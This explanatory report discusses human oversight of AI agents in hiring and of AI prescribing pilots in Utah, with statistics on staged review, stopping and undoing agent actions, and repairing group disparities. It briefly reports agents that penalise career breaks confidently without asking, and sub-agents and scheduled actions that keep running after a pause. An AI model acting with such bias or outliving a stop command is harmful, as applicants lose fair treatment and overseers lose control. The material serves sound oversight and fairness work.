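An agent can also stop and ask for help, so people don't have to find the difficult cases themselves. In Anthropic's data, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. If the hiring agent asked about 2% of applications, such as those with contradictory dates, people would need about ten hours to answer each day's 200 questions.

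Anthropic warns that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments. The bigger problem for fairness is that an agent can be biased without being uncertain. An agent that has learned to penalise career breaks may reject applicants who have them confidently, without stopping to ask a question. The employer should also count the agent's questions by group, because applicants who face more of them may drop out.

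### Utah's prescribing pilot

Utah is testing a gradual reduction in human review. On October 5, 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which an AI system prescribes creams and other topical treatments for mild to moderate acne. Patients upload photographs and answer questions about their health. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026, Becker's Hospital Review) describes three stages of oversight. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. Physicians then review prescriptions after the system has issued them, up to the 500th patient, and after that check only a weekly sample. Zaid Fadul, the company's chief medical adviser, says in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that the second stage covers about 500 more patients.

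Oversight therefore moves from a human in the loop to a human on the loop. Whether the first 100 cases justify that change depends on which errors the physicians are looking for. If they find no errors in 100 prescriptions, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. After 500 prescriptions without an error, that upper limit falls to 0.6%.

The evidence is much weaker for small groups. If only 10 of the first 100 patients had dark skin and all of them received suitable prescriptions, the error rate for patients with dark skin could still be as high as 26%. An AI that reads photographs could plausibly do worse on some skin tones, so the pilot should require a minimum number of cases from each group before reducing review.

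Reviewing a sample of decisions afterwards takes little work but can miss rare problems. If an error affects 1% of patients, a random sample of 50 prescriptions has a 39% chance of including it, and a sample of 200 has an 87% chance. Sampling also doesn't help affected patients outside the sample unless the company looks for similar cases after finding an error.

Nolla's other limits may protect patients more than the sample does. The AI handles only topical treatments, patients have weekly check-ins, and those who don't improve go to a clinician. Utah also requires monthly reports. Zach Boyd, the director of the state's AI office, told KSL that the reports cover things like the number of patients and any outcomes the company has observed. Breaking those outcomes down by group would make unequal treatment easier to detect.

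An earlier Utah pilot, run by Doctronic, renews existing prescriptions. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* explains that physicians must review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and then they check a random 10%. Counting each class separately keeps good results for common drugs from hiding mistakes with less common ones, just as checking each job separately keeps pooled results from hiding a disparity.

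According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, physicians agreed with 91% of the system's recommendations to renew in the first five months. A second physician reviewed the cases where the first had asked for more information, and at least one of the two approved the renewal in 97% of cases. The 97% figure is biased in the system's favor, because a second opinion on only the disputed cases can only raise the approval rate. A fairer check would also send some of the approved cases to a second physician. The sample was also small.

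Some physicians and other experts, including Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania, argue that AI prescribers should meet requirements as rigorous as those for human doctors before they work alone, as Sunil (2026) reports in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*.

### Making an agent earn its autonomy

Bengio and colleagues recommend relaxing approval requirements only as an agent shows it is reliable. For the hiring agent, recruiters might approve every decision on the first 1,000 applications, which would take 50 hours. The agent would then send invitations without approval, while rejections would wait three days at first and later one day. To pass each stage, the agent would have to meet limits on both its error rate and the gap between groups. After any change to its model or instructions, it would return to an earlier stage.

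Fairness is harder to verify than the error rate because it requires larger samples. With 500 applicants from each group, the 95% margin of error on the gap between selection rates is about 6 points. An agent with no measured gap after the first stage could still have a real gap that deprives group B of nearly 300 interviews a day. Stages that last only until the error rate looks acceptable will usually be too short to show that the agent treats groups equally.

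*Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) proposes setting autonomy by risk. AI could act alone on routine tasks, would need human supervision for moderately risky ones, and would only advise people on the most dangerous. This works well for surgery, where decisions are few and each is serious. In hiring, one rejection may seem only moderately important, but 5,600 a day can shape who works in an industry. Classifying the agent by the risk of a single decision would underestimate this harm, while requiring a person to make every decision would bring back the 500 hours of daily review. An employer could instead base the agent's limits on the total number of people affected, and reserve human decisions for cases that are individually serious, such as withdrawing an offer someone has already accepted.

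*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides human oversight by time and authority. Real-time overseers correct single outputs, systemic overseers look for patterns and redesign the system, and compliance overseers enforce legal and contractual duties. The paper gives group fairness as an example of something people oversee through aggregate data over days or weeks. For the hiring agent, an analyst who sees the selection rates each morning could do this. The analyst also needs the power to pause the agent, because intervening depends on both understanding the problem and being able to act on it.

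Without the power to intervene, Gaube and colleagues warn, oversight can create an illusion of control in which people are responsible for preventing harm but have no means of doing so. A recruiter whose contract requires them to supervise the agent, but who has no group figures and no pause button, would be in this position. Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that effective human oversight may sometimes be impossible, but do not say what should happen then. A reasonable answer is that the employer should reduce the agent's speed or scope until people can intervene, or not use it for that purpose.

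### When stopping or undoing fails

The EU's 2024 AI Act relies partly on people's ability to stop a high-risk system and reverse its decisions. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act's oversight rules are poorly suited to agents designed to work largely without people, and that regulators lack the tools to oversee agents effectively and intervene in their actions. In June 2026 the Council of the EU gave final approval to a delay that gives companies more time to address the problem. The high-risk duties will now apply from December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system.

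The objection has force because stopping an agent may not stop everything it has started. It may have scheduled emails in another system, passed work to other agents or left access credentials active. Bengio and colleagues list terminating such sub-agents and background tasks as a problem for future work on retiring agents. If the hiring agent's mail system holds two hours of scheduled messages, about 467 rejections will go out after someone presses the button.

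Undoing actions is even harder. Bengio and colleagues describe Google Cloud's proposal for "agent undo stacks", which group an agent's actions so that people can reverse them together. An undo stack could restore a database in which the agent has marked 5,600 applications as rejected, but it can't recall an email or undo an applicant's decision to accept a worse job elsewhere. Restoring an earlier version of the agent may not help either. Knight's attempt to roll back its software spread the fault to seven more servers, and an earlier version of a hiring agent may have penalized career breaks in the same way.

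Responsibility for stopping an agent can also be unclear. The employer may control the decisions, while a software company controls the agent and a cloud provider controls the computers it runs on. Bengio and colleagues assign the duty to reverse an agent's effects to whoever controls the environment where it runs, but that may be more than one company. The contract should state who can stop the agent at any hour and how quickly they must do it.

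These problems are good reasons not to rely on a stop button alone. They matter much less for a holding period, because an employer doesn't have to recall a rejection it hasn't sent. Before launch and after major changes, the employer should also practise stopping the agent. In a drill, someone triggers the pause without warning, and the team measures how long connected systems keep sending messages. Staff then restore a known set of invented applications and check that none is missing or duplicated. If the pause takes two hours to work, the employer should allow for those two hours when deciding how long to hold rejections.

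## What should be done once a disparity is found?

The right repair depends on the cause of the disparity. Removing names won't help if the agent penalises career breaks, and new instructions won't fix a logging error that accounts for half the gap. An employer that has paused its agent should therefore find the cause before attempting a repair, starting with the explanations that are quickest to check.

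### From the log to the stage at fault

Suppose 600 of group B's 3,100 recorded rejections are really time-outs, because more of its members uploaded scanned documents that the agent couldn't open. The agent then decided only 4,400 of B's applications and advanced 43% of them, so its decisions account for about 7 points of the gap instead of 12. The 600 people whose applications timed out still need an answer, but the fault is in the document reader. The employer can find such errors by comparing the number of applications received with the number of decisions made in each group, and by checking a sample of log entries against the emails applicants received.

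The employer should then rerun a fixed set of old applications to check whether the applicant pool has changed. A change in applicants explains when the gap arose but does not excuse it. In the earlier example, layoffs gave more people in group B a career break, so the groups had unequal outcomes even though the agent treated everyone with a break alike.

The reverse can also happen. Suppose a job calls for a licence, which more members of B hold:

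| | Share of A | A advanced | Share of B | B advanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | 40% | 70% | 60% | 60% |
| No licence | 60% | 30% | 40% | 25% |
| All applicants | 100% | 46% | 100% | 46% |

The impact ratio is 1.0, but group B does worse than group A among people with the same qualification. The employer can detect this by comparing similar applicants if it defines "similar" by facts it can verify independently of the agent. Comparing applicants with the same agent score would hide any bias in the score.

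Averages can also hide unequal treatment within groups. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) tested a language model on profiles from a European freelance marketplace and found minimal average discrimination against minority groups, but the model weighted skills and experience differently for different combinations of demographic characteristics. *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models* (2026) compared eight groups defined by gender, race and education, and found that white men without degrees were rated lowest in lending, hiring and housing. An employer that assumed bias against women and racial minorities, and adjusted scores by race or sex to correct it, could widen that gap.

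To find where unequal treatment enters an agent, the employer can replay logged cases and change the group signal at one stage at a time. For the summary stage, it gives the agent the logged search results under a name from A and then under a name from B, and lets the later stages run with the original name. It repeats this for each stage. With 2,000 applications, the results might be:

| Stage where the name changes | Advancement under A names minus B names |
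|---|---|
| None (identical repeats) | 0.1 points |
| Search | 0.4 points |
| Summary | 2.1 points |
| Score | 0.3 points |
| Final decision | 0.0 points |
| All stages | 3.0 points |

If 10% of decisions flip, each figure has a 95% margin of about 1.4 points, so only the summary stage stands out. The employer can then read pairs of summaries to see how they differ. The separate effects may not add up to the total, because one stage can amplify another. To look for the rest of the 12-point gap, the employer would run the replay again with a career break as the changed detail.

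### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

Once it knows the likely cause, the employer can build many versions of the agent with different models, instructions, criteria or cut-offs, and plot each version's accuracy against its impact ratio. US law gives it a reason to look, since it can lose a case by refusing an equally effective alternative with less impact. Suppose it tries 40 versions on 4,000 past applications, half from each group. Five of them are:

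| Version | Accuracy | A advanced | B advanced | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current agent | 80.0% | 50% | 38% | 0.76 |
| Newer model | 81.0% | 51% | 37% | 0.73 |
| Shorter scoring rubric | 79.8% | 49% | 42% | 0.86 |
| No penalty for career breaks | 79.6% | 50% | 45% | 0.90 |
| No credit for experience | 74.0% | 46% | 45% | 0.98 |

If the employer decided beforehand to accept a loss of up to one point of accuracy, it would choose the version without the career-break penalty. The last version has a better ratio but makes 6 more mistakes in every 100 decisions.

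*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) proves that when groups' base rates differ, accuracy and equal selection rates conflict only above a certain level of accuracy. This answers employers who may object that the conflict is inevitable. In the earlier example, 2,500 members of A and 1,500 of B are qualified each day. A screener that advanced all of them, plus 1,000 unqualified members of B, would have equal selection rates and make 1,000 mistakes, half as many as the current agent. Nobody knows how to build that screener, so the proof does not guarantee that a search will succeed, but it shows that an agent with ordinary error rates is far from the point where the conflict is unavoidable.

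When an employer picks the version with the smallest measured gap, that version's true gap is usually larger. Suppose all 40 versions had a true gap of 12 points and the employer tested each on different applicants. Chance alone would give the best of them a measured gap of about 8.6 points. Testing every version on the same applicants reduces this effect but does not remove it, so the employer should measure the chosen version again on applications that were not used to choose it.

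Laufer and colleagues tested whether a model chosen for its small gap also has a small gap on new data. They retrained conventional models on random samples of the data, picked the one with the smallest gap out of 100 candidates, and measured it on new data. On a dataset of US incomes, the chosen decision tree's gap was 4.5 points smaller than the average candidate's. For random forests, which combine many trees, the improvement was 1.0 point, and predictions were slightly better. On a much smaller German credit dataset, where the initial gap was already small, no reduction was statistically significant. The chosen model was often not the fairest candidate on new data. It had the smallest gap only 37% of the time for random forests on the income data, and less than 2% of the time on the German data. Laufer and colleagues therefore advise against punishing a company because a version it rejected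 later turns out to be fairer.

A search for a less discriminatory model also has to stop at some point. In *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025) retrained models on income, employment and mortgage data. Across models trained the same way, the gap in selection rates between groups often varied by about 20 points, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5. After about 60 models, each additional one reduced the gap by only hundredths of a percent on average.

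They also give a rule for stopping. After t models, the chance that the next one beats the best so far is at most

1 − [(t − 1)/α + 1]^(−1/(t − 1))

where α is the permitted chance that the bound is ever wrong. With α at 5%, the bound is 11% after 60 models. If the smallest gap so far is 5 points, one more model can be expected to reduce it by at most 0.11 × 5, or about 0.6 points. After 200 models, the figure is 0.2 points. An employer could show a court this calculation as evidence that it searched long enough.

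The rule assumes that every version is a fresh random draw from one fixed procedure. An employer that rewrites its instructions after seeing each result breaks that assumption, and Hays and colleagues leave this case to future work. Cost also matters more for agents. The models Hays and colleagues used cost about $0.00004 each to train, whereas testing each of 60 versions of the hiring agent on 4,000 applications would take 240,000 runs, as many as the agent makes in 24 days.

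Accuracy is also hard to measure, because the employer never learns how most rejected applicants would have performed. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) develops a test for whether a better alternative exists when the data are finite and outcomes are known for only some people. To count as better, the alternative must be at least as accurate for each group, so a gain for group B at group A's expense does not qualify.

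### Removing inputs, changing prompts and moving the cut-off

Names are easy to remove from applications, but other details often reveal the same information. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, gave 18 language models résumés without names that differed only in languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. The models inferred ethnicity almost perfectly, with F1 scores (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) between 0.925 and 0.997. They also tended to favour details associated with Chinese and Caucasian men. Gemini 3 Flash could identify ethnicity from the list of languages alone, and its score fell to 0.13 when the researchers removed that list.

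The researchers deliberately chose stereotypical details, such as volunteering at a mosque, so real résumés may reveal less. But the experiment also shows a drawback of removing more information, because an employer that deleted every language an applicant speaks would lose a real qualification for some jobs.

Changing the prompt is easy but does not reliably reduce a disparity. Karvonen and Marks found that anti-bias instructions that worked in simple tests failed when realistic detail was added. Tan and colleagues found that asking the model for a short explanation before its decision did not consistently improve fairness, and made the disparity larger for some models. A new prompt is best tested on fresh applications, like any other candidate version of the system.

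Lowering the cut-off for everyone can raise the impact ratio without narrowing the gap in selection rates. If scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a cut-off low enough to advance 50% of B would advance 62% of A. The ratio would rise from 0.76 to 0.81 and pass the four-fifths rule. But the gap would still be 12 points, B would still get 600 fewer interviews a day than A, and the employer would have to hold 5,600 interviews instead of 4,400.

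### Overriding decisions as they are made

A shield is a program that checks the agent's decisions before they take effect and overrides some of them to keep the gap between groups within a limit. *Fairness Shields* (Cano, Henzinger and colleagues, 2024) presents shields that intervene as little as possible. For each applicant, the shield receives the person's group, the agent's recommendation and a penalty for overriding it, which can be higher when the agent is more confident.

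Suppose the limit is a 10-point gap over 100 applicants, 50 from each group. The agent would advance 25 of A and 19 of B, a 12-point gap, so reversing one of B's rejections is enough. The shield has to choose which one without seeing the later applicants. It does so by working backwards from the hundredth. Ending within the limit costs nothing, and ending outside it has infinite cost. At every earlier point, the expected future cost v is

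v = Σ P(x) × min[ v(if it follows the recommendation), c + v(if it overrides) ]

Here x is a possible next applicant with their recommendation, P(x) is the probability of that case, and c is the penalty for an override. The shield chooses the option with the lower penalty. For selection rates, it needs only the number of applicants and the number advanced in each of the two groups, so the calculation for 100 applicants takes about a second. But the upper limit on computing time grows with the fourth power of the number of applicants, so the method suits small batches better than a whole day's 10,000 applicants.

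In simulations on four datasets, classifiers without a shield broke the limit for selection rates in 44% of cases and the limit for true positive rates (equal opportunity) in 65%. Classifiers with a shield never broke either limit at the end of the batch. At a 10-point limit, equalising selection rates reduced accuracy by less than 9% on average, but equalising true positive rates reduced it by more than 50% on the German credit data, which is too much for practical use.

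Keeping each batch fair does not always keep the total fair, so Cano and colleagues also built a dynamic shield that takes earlier batches into account. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) gives an example in which 50% of group A and 35% of group B succeed in the first 1,000 decisions. The dynamic shield could then allow 50% of A and 72% of B to succeed in the next 1,000. This would bring the totals close together, but it would not help the people in B who lost out in the first batch.

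These shields do nothing until the limit is near and then take over completely. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Energy Shields for Fairness*, propose a gentler kind that overrides decisions at random, with a probability that grows as the imbalance does:

probability of an override = α × |current share − target share|^β

In the main example, two companies should each get half of the advertising slots. With α = 4 and β = 2, the shield would reverse 4% of the decisions that favoured a company if it already had 60% of the slots, and 16% if it had 70%. This may barely help, since a company that would get 60% of the slots without the shield would settle at about 58% with it. A reversal rate that rose faster as the share moved away from half would bring the share closer to half, but in hiring, random reversals could give two identical applicants different answers.

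### Are group-specific cut-offs themselves discrimination?

Using a shield or setting a different cut-off for each group requires knowing each applicant's group. To advance 44% of both groups and still hold 4,400 interviews a day, the employer would raise A's cut-off and lower B's, and each day 300 members of A would lose an interview because of their group.

Opponents of treating groups differently to correct a disparity regard it as unlawful discrimination itself, and in US hiring they have a strong case. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to use different cut-off scores on employment-related tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In *Ricci*, the Supreme Court treated discarding exam results for racial reasons as intentional discrimination. In *Students for Fair Admissions* (2023), it ruled that universities may not count an applicant's race as a plus.

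One reply is that a common cut-off can also treat people unequally. If members of B who score 60 do the job as well as members of A who score 70, a cut-off of 65 rejects some people from B in favour of less able people from A. This is a good argument that the score is faulty. It supports separate cut-offs only if the employer can't correct the score, for example by dropping the criterion that underrates B.

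The Harvard Law Review chapter *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI* gives a different answer, based on timing. Under *Ricci*, before employers use a test, they may consider how to design it to be fair to people of every race. The chapter argues that even after a system is in use, its owner may change it for future applicants, because that does not upset anyone's settled expectations. It also cites Meta, which settled a federal lawsuit over housing advertisements by adding a system that rebalances who sees them.

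The timing argument is a sound defence of choosing a fairer version of the agent and then applying the same rules to everyone. It is much weaker for separate cut-offs and shields, which use each new applicant's group. Meta's settlement concerned who sees an advertisement and did not test the rules for hiring. An employer in the United States should therefore use group data to compare versions of the agent, but not to make individual decisions.

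### Why sending uncertain cases to people can widen a gap

Another common repair is to let the agent decide only when it is confident and send the rest to people. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested this on five image and text datasets. Average accuracy on the cases the model answered improved every time, but the groups that already had high accuracy gained most. On one language task, when the model answered only the half of the cases it was most confident about, accuracy rose from 77% to 95% for the second-worst group and from 65% to 75% for the worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20. On one photo dataset, the worst group's accuracy fell.

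Deferring uncertain cases to a doctor can fail to help a group when the model makes confident mistakes about it. For example, a model trained on chest X-rays can learn to associate fluid around the lungs with the tube that doctors use to drain it. It may then confidently miss the fluid in untreated patients, who have no tube, and never refer them to a doctor. Jones and colleagues found that this problem was smaller in models trained to be about equally accurate for all groups, and that deferral with these models helped every group.

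Unequal deferral can also create a gap where none existed. Suppose the agent advances half of the applicants it decides on in each group, but defers 10% of group A and 20% of group B to recruiters, who advance 30% of those they review. Then 48% of A and 46% of B advance, which means 100 fewer interviews a day for B. The deferred applicants also wait longer. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) warns that deferral based on confidence falls more heavily on small subgroups. But the groups affected aren't always the expected ones. In *Knowing When to Defer* (2025), models that predict pupils' answers deferred 19–22% of cases for every gender category, but 15–18% for younger pupils and 22–29% for older ones, probably because the older pupils' questions were harder.

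Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, argue that withholding uncertain predictions from human decision-makers creates a faster and a slower track, which can amount to unlawful discrimination under UK law if one group is put on the slower track more often. They prefer showing every prediction and flagging the uncertain ones with a warning. They consider this easier to justify legally but say it is unclear whether it leads to better decisions.

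Attempts to correct a disparity can make it worse, as Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) found in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*. Participants in their experiments received a list of plausible answers from a model, with a longer list when the model was less certain. The lists improved accuracy more for some groups of cases than for others. Making the lists contain the right answer equally often for every group increased the disparity, because the harder groups then got longer, less useful lists. Cresswell and colleagues recommend equalising the length of the lists instead.

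An agent can also refer cases to human reviewers because they look unfair. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) describes a classifier that does this by comparing similar people. The decisions this classifier still made itself were fairer than those of a classifier that referred only uncertain cases. Final outcomes still depend on the reviewers, so an employer should record referral rates, waiting times and results for each group.

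### Putting things right for people already rejected

Repairing the agent does not help the people it has already rejected. Suppose the career-break penalty in the earlier example lasted ten days. The agent advanced 20% of applicants with a break and 50% of those without, and 2,000 members of B with a break applied each day. It therefore rejected 16,000 of them over the ten days. About 6,000 of those would have advanced without the penalty, but nobody can identify them from the log.

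The employer can search the log for every rejected applicant who had a career break and reassess them without the penalty. It should include members of A with breaks, because the same fault affected them and selecting people by group would raise the legal problem again. It should add interviews without cancelling any it has already offered. If it has filled the job, it can offer the affected applicants an interview for the next similar vacancy.

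Appeals are a poor substitute for this search. If 2% of the 16,000 appealed, the employer would review 320 cases and leave the rest as they were. *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI* notes that appeals give relief to individuals but do not correct a bias in the system. Appeals are still useful for errors that affect only one person, such as a misread date. The chapter describes a New Jersey bill that would let employees contest an automated decision and obtain a written statement of specific reasons. For the hiring agent, a useful notice would tell applicants that a fault may have affected their result, what the employer is doing about it, and how to correct their information or request a human review.

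Before restarting the agent, the employer should repeat the matched-set test for names, run the same test for career breaks, and check that accuracy has not fallen on new applications. It can then run the agent on a day's applications without acting on the decisions. With 5,000 people in each group, this trial measures the gap to within about 2 points. If the search predicted a 5-point gap and the trial shows a 9-point gap, the repair has not worked as expected, and the employer should return to the diagnosis before the agent rejects anyone else.
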